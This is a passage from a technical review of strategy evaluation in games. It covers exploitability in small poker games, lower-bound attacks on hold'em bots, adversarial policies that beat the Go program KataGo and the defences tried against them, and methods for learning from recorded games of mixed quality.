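The three-card poker game is small enough to calculate exploitability by hand. N and C never bluff, but B and D do. With a queen, N and B fold, while C and D call. At worst, N loses 1/6 of a chip per game to B, C loses 1/6 to N, B loses 1/3 to D, and D loses 1/3 to C. Only these four opponents need checking, because a mix of them can't earn more than the best of them, and plays that none of them uses, such as folding a king, never earn more against them than the plays they do use.

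The equilibrium strategy, which bluffs and calls one time in three, loses nothing to any of them.

These figures cover one deal in each seat. They add up how far a strategy can fall short, in each seat, of what an equilibrium strategy secures there. In three-card poker, an equilibrium strategy wins 1/18 of a chip per deal in the first seat and loses 1/18 in the second. An opponent can hold N to zero in the first seat, a shortfall of 1/18, and can win 1/6 from it in the second, a shortfall of 1/9, for a total of 1/6. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages over the seats instead, which halves the figures to 1/12 and 1/6.

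The table compares exploitability with average returns in three fields.

| Strategy | Exploitability | Everyone else plays B | Everyone else plays C | N, B, C and D equally common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N | 1/6 | −1/6 | +1/6 | 0 |
| C | 1/6 | +1/6 | 0 | +1/12 |
| B | 1/3 | 0 | −1/6 | −1/12 |
| D | 1/3 | +1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

When every opponent plays B, D ranks first, even though no strategy in the table is more exploitable. The equilibrium strategy scores zero. N ranks last, despite being one of the two least exploitable of the other four strategies.

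If a share p of the field plays B and the rest play C, then N averages (1 − 2p)/6 chips per game, C averages p/6, and D averages (2p − 1)/3. N does best when fewer than a third of the opponents play B, C does best between one-third and two-thirds, and D does best above that. The equilibrium strategy averages zero for every p and never comes first. But a player who chose D because all the opponents played B would lose 1/3 of a chip per game if they all switched to C, while the equilibrium strategy would still break even.

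In larger games, an equilibrium strategy profits from an opponent's outright mistakes, though often less than it could. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent with a standard learning method and played a near-equilibrium strategy against it. The near-equilibrium strategy won only 30% of what a best response would have won in Leduc poker, a small test game, and 87% in Liar's Dice, a game of bluffing about hidden dice.

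### Lower bounds in no-limit hold'em

Computing an exact best response requires going through the whole game. This is barely possible in limit hold'em, which has roughly 10¹⁴ decision points, but the no-limit version in the Annual Computer Poker Competition has more than 10¹⁶⁰. Lisý and Bowling, in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, therefore looked for lower bounds on a best response's winnings. Any opponent provides one, because if it wins 3 big blinds a hand from a program, a best response wins at least 3. The worst losses of the rock-paper-scissors programs in the previous section were bounds of this kind.

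Their method, local best response, plays real hands against the program:

1. At the start of a hand, it treats every pair of cards the program could hold as equally likely.
2. After each of the program's actions, it looks up how often the program would take that action with each hand, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.
3. It estimates the value of calling and of various bets, assuming that the program may fold to a bet but that nobody bets again afterwards.
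4. It takes the action with the highest estimate, or folds if none is above zero.

Suppose the pot holds 10 chips and the attacker would win 55% of the time if the betting stopped, so checking is worth 5.5 chips. If the attacker bets 10, the program folds 40% of the time, and the attacker wins 45% of the time when the program calls. The bet is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0.45 × 20 − 0.55 × 10) = 6.1 chips, so the attacker bets.

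Lisý and Bowling tested two versions of the University of Alberta's Hyperborean, along with Slumbot and Act1, which finished second and third in the 2016 competition. The figures are the attacker's winnings in big blinds per hand. In the last two columns, the attacker only checked or called until the third of the four betting rounds.

| Program | Fold or call only | 56 bet sizes, all rounds | Pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds |
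|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 4.04 | 5.06 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 3.85 | 4.68 |
| Slumbot | 0.52 | 0.76 | 4.02 | 3.76 |
| Act1 | 0.41 | 2.43 | 2.60 | 3.30 |

A player who folds every hand loses one big blind in one seat and half of one in the other, or 0.75 big blinds per hand on average. Every program in the table can lose more than four times as much. The matches among the top three programs in 2016 had margins below 0.024 big blinds per hand, less than a hundredth of what each program in the table can lose.

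The programs had weaknesses of this size because each had solved a simplified game that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. The programs lose most of this amount even when the attacker bets only the size of the pot or all-in, which these simplified games nearly always allow. Grouping hands therefore accounts for more of the loss than unfamiliar bet sizes do.

Folding every hand ranks ahead of all four programs by exploitability, even though any sensible opponent beats a player who always folds. In this case, the worst-case ranking is almost useless for predicting results against ordinary opponents. It is still useful to the programs' developers, who had been trying to approximate an equilibrium and learned that their programs were far from one.

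### When an attack fails

Local best response gives a lower bound on exploitability, so it can prove that a strategy is exploitable but not that it is safe. With all 56 bet sizes available from the first round, it won only 0.57 to 0.76 big blinds per hand from three of the programs, about as much as it would win from a player who always folds. It assumes that no one will bet later, so it bets too early, before it has much information about the opponent's cards. Testing with this version alone would have missed most of the programs' weakness.

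Lisý and Bowling also attacked a program that kept every combination of cards separate but considered only pot-sized and all-in bets. Limited to the same bets, local best response lost 0.54 big blinds a hand, although an exact best response with the same limit wins 0.09. When local best response could choose from 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2.40.

Ranking programs by these bounds is risky because a better attack might reverse the order. The highest bound is 3.30 for Act1 and 4.02 for Slumbot, so Act1 looks less exploitable, even though Slumbot beat it in the competition.

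Timbers and colleagues replaced the poker-specific rules with a neural network that learns, using search, to beat one fixed opponent. They tested both methods on very simple hold'em players whose exact exploitability they could calculate. Against a player that acts at random, the learned attacker found 98.9% of the exploitability and local best response found 64.6%. Against one that always calls, the learned attacker found 69% and local best response found 99.1%, because its assumption about future betting was exactly right for that player. Since each figure is a lower bound, an evaluator can run both attacks and keep the higher one.

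In chess, the learned attack failed against a beatable opponent. Timbers and colleagues trained a program in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game player, and attacked copies saved during training. The attack worked on the copy from 50,000 training steps but not on copies from 100,000 steps or later. Yet the program could not beat Stockfish, a standard chess program, above level 5. The attacker started from random play and, as far as the researchers could tell, never won often enough to learn what worked.

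### A weak Go program that beats a superhuman one

The best-known successful attack is on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing itself, and it searches possible continuations before each move. The number of visits measures how much it searches. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

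The adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position, which let it predict KataGo's replies during its search, but it had no access to the network's weights. Training started against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game at a point where the scoring rules for computer Go favoured the adversary. A rule against early passing stopped this, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the protected version.

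The researchers then trained a new adversary against the protected version, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary sets up a small group of stones, gets KataGo to surround it with a ring, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only a move before the capture. The adversary used 600 visits per move in all the games below.

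| KataGo's visits per move | Rule against early passing | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search helps, but when KataGo was given a billion visits in five positions where it had made a mistake with a million, it still chose a losing move in all five.

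The adversary plays Go badly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it in both of their games, by 65.5 and 36.5 points (*Human games*, the project's game records). The adversary also played more than 2,300 games on a public server, where it was ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and human amateurs beat the adversary.

The margins in this cycle are too large for luck to explain. A person isn't a fixed strategy, but the adversary's low rank comes from games against many people. The adversary did choose its moves assuming that its human opponents would reply like KataGo. A version that modelled people correctly might do better against them, though Wang and colleagues doubt it would do much better. That version would also be a different strategy, so the cycle would remain for the one they tested.

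Wang and colleagues contrast this result with Czarnecki and colleagues' claim that games become more transitive as skill increases. The result and the claim are compatible if skill means closeness to perfect play. A perfect Go player would not be part of this cycle, and KataGo's results against people and other programs had made it look closer to perfect than it was.

### Whether the defences hold

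KataGo's developers responded to the ring attack in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of training games, at first, from positions where the attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the new networks, and it won 47% of 400 games against a May 2023 network using 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks and added two more. For the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training an adversary against the latest KataGo. For the second, they built a Go program that replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, a type of neural network that relates distant parts of the board directly. They then trained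 new adversaries against each defended program. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, their summary of the work.

| Defended program | Type of attack | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
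| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence works well against the attacks it was built for. After the nine rounds, the defended KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries when it used at least a little search. But a new adversary could still find a ring of a different size or shape that worked, even though people find these variations about equally easy to defend against. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from taking one back.

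In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer suggests that the network doesn't generalize well enough from ordinary fights to fights around rings. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, and a huge number of fights are possible around them, depending on the size of the ring, what is inside it and how much room each group has. Each adversary finds one or two of the gaps in what the network has learned.

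*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. In a test using 24 games supplied by Wang's team, the network lowered the attack's chance of success from 70.44% to 23.91%. This looks promising, but resisting an existing attack is easier than resisting a new adversary trained against the network. Earlier defences also did well against existing attacks until someone trained a new adversary against them.

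### Opponents who may never appear

As far as the researchers know, no one exploited these weaknesses in the first three years or so after KataGo's release in 2019, even though many Go players and professionals used it. During that time, its average results were a much better guide to what users would see than its worst case. The same applies to the poker programs, because local best response requires looking up how a program would play every possible hand, which an ordinary opponent can't do.

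However, a worst case can become common once people know about it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on Wang's team, learned the ring attack from the adversary's game records and used it without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest available on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Others have since used ring attacks to beat several leading Go programs.

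KataGo looks much stronger against ordinary strong play. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one in July 2026. But *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) reports that Shin had a two-stone head start and five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. He still lost the first game badly. This was a newer KataGo than the program Pelrine beat, so the two results aren't a controlled comparison. Still, the weakness that let Pelrine beat KataGo after giving it a nine-stone head start would be very hard to guess from a match like Shin's.

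How much the worst case should count depends on who can study the strategy and what they stand to gain. A best response is a much smaller threat to a poker program that plays anonymous strangers for an evening than to one that plays for large sums every day with unchanging weights.

### Worst cases that cannot separate players

In Connect Four, the exploitability of a strategy that never randomises can only be 0, 1/2 or 1. A perfect opponent wins every game in which this strategy moves second. When the strategy moves first, its worst result may be a win, a draw or a loss. Its average over the two seats is then 0, −1/2 or −1, and its exploitability is that average with the sign reversed.

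A player who always drops a disc in the leftmost open column has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who knows this can easily win from either seat. A nearly perfect player who makes one losing mistake, in a position that an opponent can steer towards, also has an exploitability of 1. In the second seat, every player scores −1 against the strongest opponent, so a player who holds out until the 41st disc gets the same score as one who loses on the seventh.

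Timbers and colleagues make the same point about chess, where a strong program that loses to one particularly clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, the adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits means that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.946, where the maximum is 1. The adversary loses to beginners, but its exploitability can't be much higher than KataGo's.

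Poker is less affected because winnings vary in size and good strategies randomise, so exploitability can take many values. Even in poker, exploitability ranks a strategy that always folds above Slumbot.

Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how hard it is to learn to exploit a strategy, for example by how much training an attacker needs. This can reveal progress that exploitability misses. Tseng's team trained an adversary against a version of KataGo that had been through nine rounds of defence. When KataGo used 256 visits, the adversary won more than 60% of games after about 500 GPU-days of training, which was faster than the original adversary's progress against the undefended KataGo. When KataGo used 4,096 visits, the new adversary won only 4% of games even after about 1,400 GPU-days, whereas the original adversary eventually beat the undefended KataGo almost every time.

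The computing power needed for an attack also depends on the attacker's method and starting point. The adversary that won 42% of games against the same defended program at 65,536 visits had developed over all nine rounds, and its training took about a quarter as much computing power as the program's own. An evaluator who had tried only the other adversary would have greatly overestimated the computing power needed to beat that program at high visit counts.

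## Rewards in recorded games of Pong, poker and Connect Four

Unlike a tournament organiser, a program that learns from recorded games may not know who played whom and may be unable to arrange more games. It has to copy the good play from a set of games by unnamed players of very different ability. Returns are an imperfect guide to which games are worth copying, because they also depend on luck and on the opponents.

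### Keeping only the winning games

The simplest filter keeps only the winning games. In three-card poker, where each trajectory covers one deal, the learner then copies only the trajectories that won chips. This filter distorts the data even when every recorded player follows the equilibrium strategy, which bluffs with a jack one time in three and calls with a queen one time in three.

A first player with a jack can't win a showdown, so the only way to win is to bet and have the opponent fold. Every winning trajectory that starts with a jack in the first seat therefore contains a bluff. A second player who folds a queen loses the ante, so every winning trajectory with a queen facing a bet contains a call. The copy bluffs with every jack and calls with every queen. (No winning trajectory has a jack facing a bet, so assume that the copy folds there.)

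This is strategy D from the earlier sections, which loses 1/3 of a chip per game to its best response. Although the file contained only unexploitable play, the filter produced a strategy as exploitable as any of the original four. More games wouldn't help, because the filter always removes the hands in which a player checked with a jack or folded a queen.

Filtering trajectories by return can also select the most exploitable players. For their ELA method, Lei and colleagues generated 500-round matches of rock-paper-scissors between players with biases of 0, 0.2 and 0.5. A player with bias p chooses a favourite move with probability (1 + 2p)/3 and each of the others with probability (1 − p)/3. When players with biases p and q favour different moves, the one whose favourite wins gains pq per round on average. If both have a bias of 0.5, that player gains about 125 points per match on average,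 and the opponent loses as many. The unbiased player, who follows the equilibrium strategy, averages zero with a standard deviation of about 18. If a learner keeps only returns above 100, almost every trajectory will therefore come from the most biased players, who are also the most exploitable.

In Pong and limit hold'em, Lei and colleagues tried training only on winning trajectories, which helped some learners and hurt others. They say it hurts learners that estimate the reward from each action, because those learners are trained only on games that turned out well. In hold'em, filtering by return would also have discarded many of the experts' trajectories.

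Filtering also leaves less data to learn from. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) trained programs to copy human games of StarCraft II and tested them against a strong built-in opponent.

| Training games | Number of trajectories | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Players rated above 3500 | 2,776,466 | 84% |
| Players rated above 6000 | 64,894 | 65% |
| Players rated above 6000, wins only | 32,447 | 51% |
| Players rated above 3500, then wins by players above 6200 | 2,776,466, then 21,836 | 89% |

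Dropping the losses halved the data, which may explain most of the fall from 65% to 51%. The last row suggests that wins by strong players are useful for refining a program that has already learned from all players' games. Each figure comes from a single trained program, so small differences may be due to chance.

### One vector per trajectory

Lei and colleagues estimate how each trajectory's player plays, then pool the returns of trajectories with similar play rather than judging each trajectory by its own return. They extended ELA into a second method, STRIL, published in 2025.

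The STRIL experiments used eight players in Pong and seven each in limit hold'em and Connect Four. The players were programs saved at different stages of training, so each dataset mixed strong and weak play. The hold'em players were two experts, three mid-level players and two novices. Every player played every other, producing 64,000 trajectories for Pong and 49,000 for each of the other games. The learner receives no information about which player produced a trajectory, and it receives the returns for only 5% of them.

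STRIL first gives each trajectory a vector, a short list of numbers meant to describe its player's strategy. The vector has eight numbers in Pong and two in the other games, all initially random. A recurrent neural network, shared by all trajectories, predicts each action from the vector and from everything the player has seen and done so far. Training adjusts the network and each trajectory's vector to make the predictions more accurate.

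Suppose a file contains games by two rock-paper-scissors players, one who favours paper and one who favours rock. Without the vectors, the network would start each match by predicting a blend of the two styles. It can predict more accurately if the first player's trajectories have one kind of vector and the second player's have another. Trajectories with similar play therefore end up with similar vectors, even though the network is not given the players' identities. In Pong, the vectors formed a separate cluster for each player.

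A player's actions also depend on what the opponent does. The network already receives the opponent's visible behaviour in its observations, so the vector doesn't need to describe it. Lei and colleagues chose this design because a network that compresses a whole trajectory into a vector could mix information about the opponent into the description of the player. Their method assumes that a player uses one strategy throughout a trajectory.

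### Randomness and exploited level

STRIL can score the trajectories in two ways. The randomness indicator needs no returns. It adds up the entropy of the network's predictions over all the actions in a trajectory:

RI = the sum over actions of H(p), where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of option i. Entropy is zero when the network gives one action a probability of 1 and highest when all the options are equally likely. STRIL treats a lower total as better. This is reasonable for programs that start out moving at random and become more predictable as they train, but in rock-paper-scissors it would rank "always rock" above the even mix. Lei and colleagues raise this objection to ILEED, the earlier imitation method they take the assumption from.

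The exploited level uses the returns. For a strategy a, it is

EL(a) = the mean of f(b, a) over the opponents b in the file that a does not beat

The exploited level is the player's average loss against the opponents it loses to or ties with. It excludes wins because a large win may only mean that the opponent was weak. An equilibrium strategy in a symmetric zero-sum game never loses on average, so its exploited level is zero.

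The method estimates a trajectory's exploited level by averaging the known returns of trajectories with similar vectors, excluding wins. A small neural network learns to predict this average from the vector and is then used to score the 95% of trajectories without returns.

Lei and colleagues considered using the largest loss, which would be closer to exploitability. But the largest loss is unstable because it depends on a single trajectory. It can also be too low when several strategies could have produced the same trajectory. Suppose a trajectory is equally likely to come from a player who always chooses rock, one who always chooses paper, and one who always chooses scissors. Each player is fully exploitable, but averaging their strategies first would hide this, because an equal mix of the three is not exploitable at all.

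Finally, STRIL keeps the trajectories with the lowest scores and passes them to an ordinary imitation method.

### What the rewards showed

In Pong, the rewards only partly matched the players' strength. Whoever the opponent was, the best player's trajectories had consistently good returns and the worst player's consistently bad, but the other players' returns varied with the opponent. In hold'em, low rewards identified the very poor players but didn't reliably separate the better ones. In Connect Four, the rewards were inconsistent even among trajectories of the same player.

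The two indicators did better. In hold'em, both ranked the players correctly by level. In Pong, the exploited level identified players 4 and 8, who had the best results. The randomness indicator rated players 5, 6 and 8 highly. It included player 5 because that player was the most predictable in the file, although player 5 ranked only sixth of eight and lost heavily to players 6, 7 and 8.

To test the filters, Lei and colleagues trained programs on the filtered files and played each program against every player in the file, using 2,000 test games. They reported each program's worst score, which is its average result against the opponent that did best against it. The first three rows below are for behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions. The last row is for ILEED, which already gives less weight to players who look random.

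| Game and learner | Whole file | Randomness filter | Exploited-level filter | Dominant player's games only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, behaviour cloning | −0.832 | −0.613 | −0.343 | −0.044 |
| Hold'em, behaviour cloning | −1.255 | 0.532 | 0.662 | 0.464 |
| Connect Four, behaviour cloning | −0.353 | 0.255 | 0.471 | 0.407 |
| Connect Four, ILEED | 0.250 | 0.267 | 0.203 | 0.005 |

The improvements for behaviour cloning are much larger than the variation between repeated runs. In Pong, the copy of the whole file lost about 92% of its games against the opponent that beat it most often, while the copy of the exploited-level selection lost about 67% against its own. The last column requires knowing which player was best, which the learner would not know.

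Filtering did not help ILEED in Connect Four. The weaker players there also played more randomly, as ILEED assumes, and the filters mainly removed useful data.

The scores above zero are odd because, if the seats were balanced, a perfect copy of the best player would tie with the original, so its worst score couldn't be above zero. The Pong result fits this. But in hold'em and Connect Four, the copies of the dominant player beat every player in the file, including the original. A copy can sometimes improve on the original by smoothing out random mistakes. The copies may also have had the better seat, since moving first is an advantage in Connect Four and Lei and colleagues don't mention balancing the seats. A seat advantage would have helped all the learners alike, so the filters probably did help. But a positive score might not mean that a learner was better than every player in the file.

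The researchers also searched for the best cut-off for each learner and game. The exploited-level filter generally improved as it kept less of the file, down to 10%, and then often got worse at 5%. The best cut-off for the randomness filter was 40% in some cases and 10% in others. A learner with only the file would have to guess the cut-off, so its results could be worse than those in the table.

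### Unequal opponents can explain the rewards

The varying rewards show that returns depend on the opponent, but they are not evidence of cycles. An additive table can also produce the pattern in the Pong file, where the best player does well against everyone, the worst does badly against everyone, and the results of the players in between depend on the opponent.

Each of the three files also has a dominant player. In Pong, no opponent beat the copies of that player by more than a few hundredths of a point per game, so the original is unlikely to have been part of a cycle with large margins. The other players could still form cycles, but showing this would require reliable head-to-head results.

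In the rock-paper-scissors file, unlike the others, the biased players form cycles by design. Filtering by return is most harmful in this file, and the exploited level has a clear advantage. A player with a strong bias towards paper sometimes wins by 125 points and sometimes loses by 125, while the unbiased player stays close to zero, so ignoring the wins ranks the unbiased player first.

### How far the exploited level can be trusted

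Lei and colleagues justify the exploited level with a simple case in which a game has n pure strategies, the opponents are mixes of these, and every mix is equally likely. They conclude that if exactly one pure strategy beats the player, the exploited level is the exploitability divided by n + 1. Their example is the paper-heavy strategy from the first section, which has an exploitability of 2/3. Both papers give its exploited level as 1/6.

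The correct value is 2/9. If the opponent plays scissors with probability s, the paper-heavy player loses

(2/3)s − (1/3)(1 − s) = s − 1/3

per round. This is a loss when s is above 1/3. The set of all mixes can be drawn as a triangle, and the mixes with s above 1/3 form a smaller triangle inside it. The loss is 2/3 at the corner where the opponent always plays scissors and zero at the other two corners. It changes linearly in between, so its mean over the triangle is the mean of the three corner values, (2/3 + 0 + 0)/3 = 2/9. With n pure strategies, the same argument gives the exploitability divided by n.

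The papers instead calculate the height of the centre of gravity of the solid under the graph, which is lower than the graph's mean height. This mistake does little harm because the exploited level is still proportional to exploitability, so it ranks strategies in the same order.

The assumption that only one pure strategy beats the player matters more. Compare two other mixes in rock-paper-scissors:

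| Rock, paper, scissors | Pure strategies that beat it | Exploitability | Exploited level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 | Paper and scissors | 1/6 | 4/45, about 0.089 |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | Scissors | 1/4 | 1/12, about 0.083 |

The second mix is more exploitable but has the lower exploited level. So even with perfect measurement and evenly spread opponents, the exploited level can rank two strategies in the wrong order.

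In a real file, the score also depends on which players are in it. If none of them favours scissors, the paper-heavy player loses only by bad luck and looks about as safe as the even mix. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate fails when the trajectories with known returns cover too few kinds of player. Their tests have a similar limit, because they measure a player's worst score only against opponents in the file. A file of KataGo's games recorded before the ring attack was discovered would have made KataGo look nearly unexploitable.

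Luck also distorts the estimate. The definition uses expected payoffs, but the estimate averages the returns of individual trajectories after dropping the wins, so it includes matches that an equilibrium player loses by chance. Over 500 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, the even mix trails by about 15 points on average in the matches it loses. The paper-heavy player loses to scissors by 333 points, so the even mix still ranks higher.

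Shorter trajectories are more of a problem. If each one covered a single game scored +1 or −1, every player who lost at all would have an exploited level of 1. In hold'em, a player who folded every hand would lose only a small forced bet each time and could look better than an expert who sometimes calls and loses. The Connect Four trajectories are listed as 200 steps long, but a game lasts at most 42 moves, so each trajectory may cover several games, which would reduce the problem.

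### Learners that aim for a high return

Another approach keeps all the games and uses their returns as labels. The best-known version is the Decision Transformer, a network that learns to predict each recorded action from the situation and the return that followed. When it plays, the user specifies a high return, and the network chooses actions that led to such returns in the recorded games.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the strategy that this method learns from unlimited data as

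P(move | situation, return) = P(move | situation) × P(return | situation, move) / P(return | situation)

The first factor is how often the recorded players chose the move. The second is how often the requested return followed, which depends on luck and on the recorded opponents. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the method finds a nearly optimal strategy if actions have almost fixed consequences and the requested return is common enough in the file. In a file with many different opponents, the consequences can vary too much even in Connect Four, because the result of a move depends on the opponent's reply.

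*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives a gambling example with two actions. The safe action always earns 1 point. The gamble earns 1 point half the time and loses 6 the other half, for an average of −2.5. Players in the recorded data choose both equally often. A third of the trajectories that earned exactly 1 point used the gamble, so a learner that aims for 1 point gambles a third of the time. It averages about −0.17 points however much data it has, although the safe action would earn it 1 point every time.

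Their method, ESPER, groups trajectories by how the player acted and replaces each return with the average for its group. The gamble then gets a label of −2.5, and the learner avoids it. Paster and colleagues also tested ESPER in Connect Four against an opponent who occasionally fails to block the right-hand column, so a poor attack there sometimes wins. The learner that aimed for individual returns averaged 0.8 out of a possible 1, while ESPER averaged 0.99.

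Averaging rewards over many games reduces the effect of luck, but the result still depends on the recorded opponents. Suppose two moves appear equally often in a file of recorded games. One is a trap that wins if the opponent falls for it and loses otherwise, and 90% of the recorded opponents fell for it. The other is a solid move that won against half of the recorded opponents and drew with the rest.

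| What the learner aims for | How often it plays the trap | Average against the recorded opponents | Average against an opponent who replies correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A return of +1 | 64% | 0.69 | −0.64 |
| The highest average | 100% | 0.80 | −1 |
| The best worst case | 0% | 0.50 | 0 |

The trap is the right choice if future opponents will resemble the recorded ones, but a terrible choice against someone who knows how to answer it. In *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer*, Tang, Marques and colleagues (2024) prove that in games without chance, the learner is sure to reach its requested return if its new opponent behaves as opponents did in the recorded games with that return. If the return is high, those may be games in which the opponent played badly.

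The ARDT method replaces each return with an estimate of the worst case, which is the lowest value that any recorded reply by the opponent could lead to if the learner then makes its best recorded move, and so on to the end of the game. It calculates this estimate with a modified form of least squares, in which errors in one direction count 99 times as much as errors in the other. This pulls the estimate towards the minimum for the opponent's replies and towards the maximum for the learner's moves.

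Tang and colleagues tested ARDT in Connect Four on a file that mixed nearly random games with nearly perfect ones. The learner always moved first. The opponent played a perfect move with the probability shown and otherwise moved at random.

| Chance of a perfect move | Decision Transformer | ESPER | ARDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 50% | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| 70% | −0.57 | −0.42 | 0.02 |
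| 100% | −1.00 | −0.98 | −1.00 |

ARDT did much better than the other two methods against the 70% opponent, but its lead over ESPER against the 50% opponent is within the variation between runs. All three lost essentially every game against a perfect opponent, although a perfect first player would have won. ARDT can account only for replies that appear in the recorded games, so it still rates a trap as safe if no recorded opponent found the answer to it.

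The method is also better suited to games like Connect Four, because it assumes that the opponent sees each move before replying. Under this assumption, every move in rock-paper-scissors has a worst case of −1, so the labels give no reason to prefer one mix of moves to another. Pong has simultaneous moves and poker has hidden cards, so worst-case labels for single moves may also miss the value of being unpredictable in those games.

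ARDT can also overrate a move when chance affects what happens next. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (Tang, Cheng and Kumar, 2025) gives an example with three opening moves. After the first, the opponent's best reply leads to a position worth 5 points 90% of the time and one worth 15 points 10% of the time, for an expected value of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6. The other two moves are worth 8 points whatever the opponent does. ARDT can overrate the first move because it looks for the best outcome that followed, including the rare 15.

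The newer method, CART, averages over chance before it finds the opponent's best reply, so it values the three moves at 6, 8 and 8. CART had the best average worst-case return across five small invented games. The data for those games came from random play and included every possible trajectory, which would be infeasible in hold'em or Connect Four.

### What the file must contain

Some files don't contain enough information for any method to find a safe strategy. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) proves this with two small games. The tables show the payoff to the row player, which the column player tries to keep low.

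| Game 1 | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Bottom | **0** | 0.75 |

| Game 2 | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Bottom | **1** | 0.75 |

The file may contain any number of matches for three of the cells, but it has none in which the players chose bottom and left. Game 1 and Game 2 give the same rewards in the three recorded cells. The safe choice in Game 1 is top, which guarantees 0.25, because bottom could earn nothing, whereas in Game 2 it is bottom, which guarantees 0.75.

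In both games, the bottom row always earned 0.75 in the recorded data, while the top row averaged 0.375 if the file contains its two cells equally often. The learner can't tell from these returns whether the bottom row is the safer or the riskier one. Its best protection is to choose each row half the time, which guarantees 0.125 less than the safer row in either game. No other mix has a smaller shortfall in both.

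For a single-player task, the file only needs to cover an optimal strategy, but Cui and Du show that for a two-player game it must cover each player's equilibrium strategy against every strategy the other player could use. With enough data of this kind, their algorithm gets as close to equilibrium as desired. If even one of these combinations may be missing, no algorithm can always succeed. The result also holds when players take turns, as in Connect Four.

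A dataset from seven or eight players is unlikely to meet this condition in a large game. Skilled players may never try the moves that would expose a weakness, and unskilled players may not know how to follow them up. Filtering can make this worse by removing unusual play. STRIL at least selects trajectories by the player's strategy, so it can keep a strong player's games against weak opponents.

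Even a learner that exactly copies how equilibrium players act in every situation they reach can be highly exploitable, because an opponent may steer the game into a situation the experts never visited (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026, *Matching Multiple Experts*). In Connect Four, for example, records of perfect players who always open in the centre contain no replies to an opening at the edge. The paper shows that the problem disappears if the experts visit every possible situation and the learner copies them exactly.

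Badly played games can therefore be useful for learning what the rules allow and what different moves lead to. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Equilibrium Finding*, train a network on recorded games to predict the next situation and the rewards after any action, then compute an equilibrium in this learned model of the game. In two small poker games, the approach did well on files of random play, which cover many situations, and slightly worse on files of expert play. Direct imitation did better on expert play than on random play.

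A blend of the two strategies did better than either one. But Li, Wang and colleagues chose the blend by measuring the exploitability of 11 candidates in the real game, which a learner with only recorded games cannot do.

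## Ranking methods that allow for cycles

No rating with one number per player can reproduce a cycle. An evaluator who knows the expected payoff of every pairing can look for strategies, or mixes of strategies, that do well against all the others in the table. The three-strategy table from earlier, in which A beats B and B beats C by 0.3 + c each while A beats C by 0.6 − c, is small enough to try most of these methods on by hand.

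### Nash averaging

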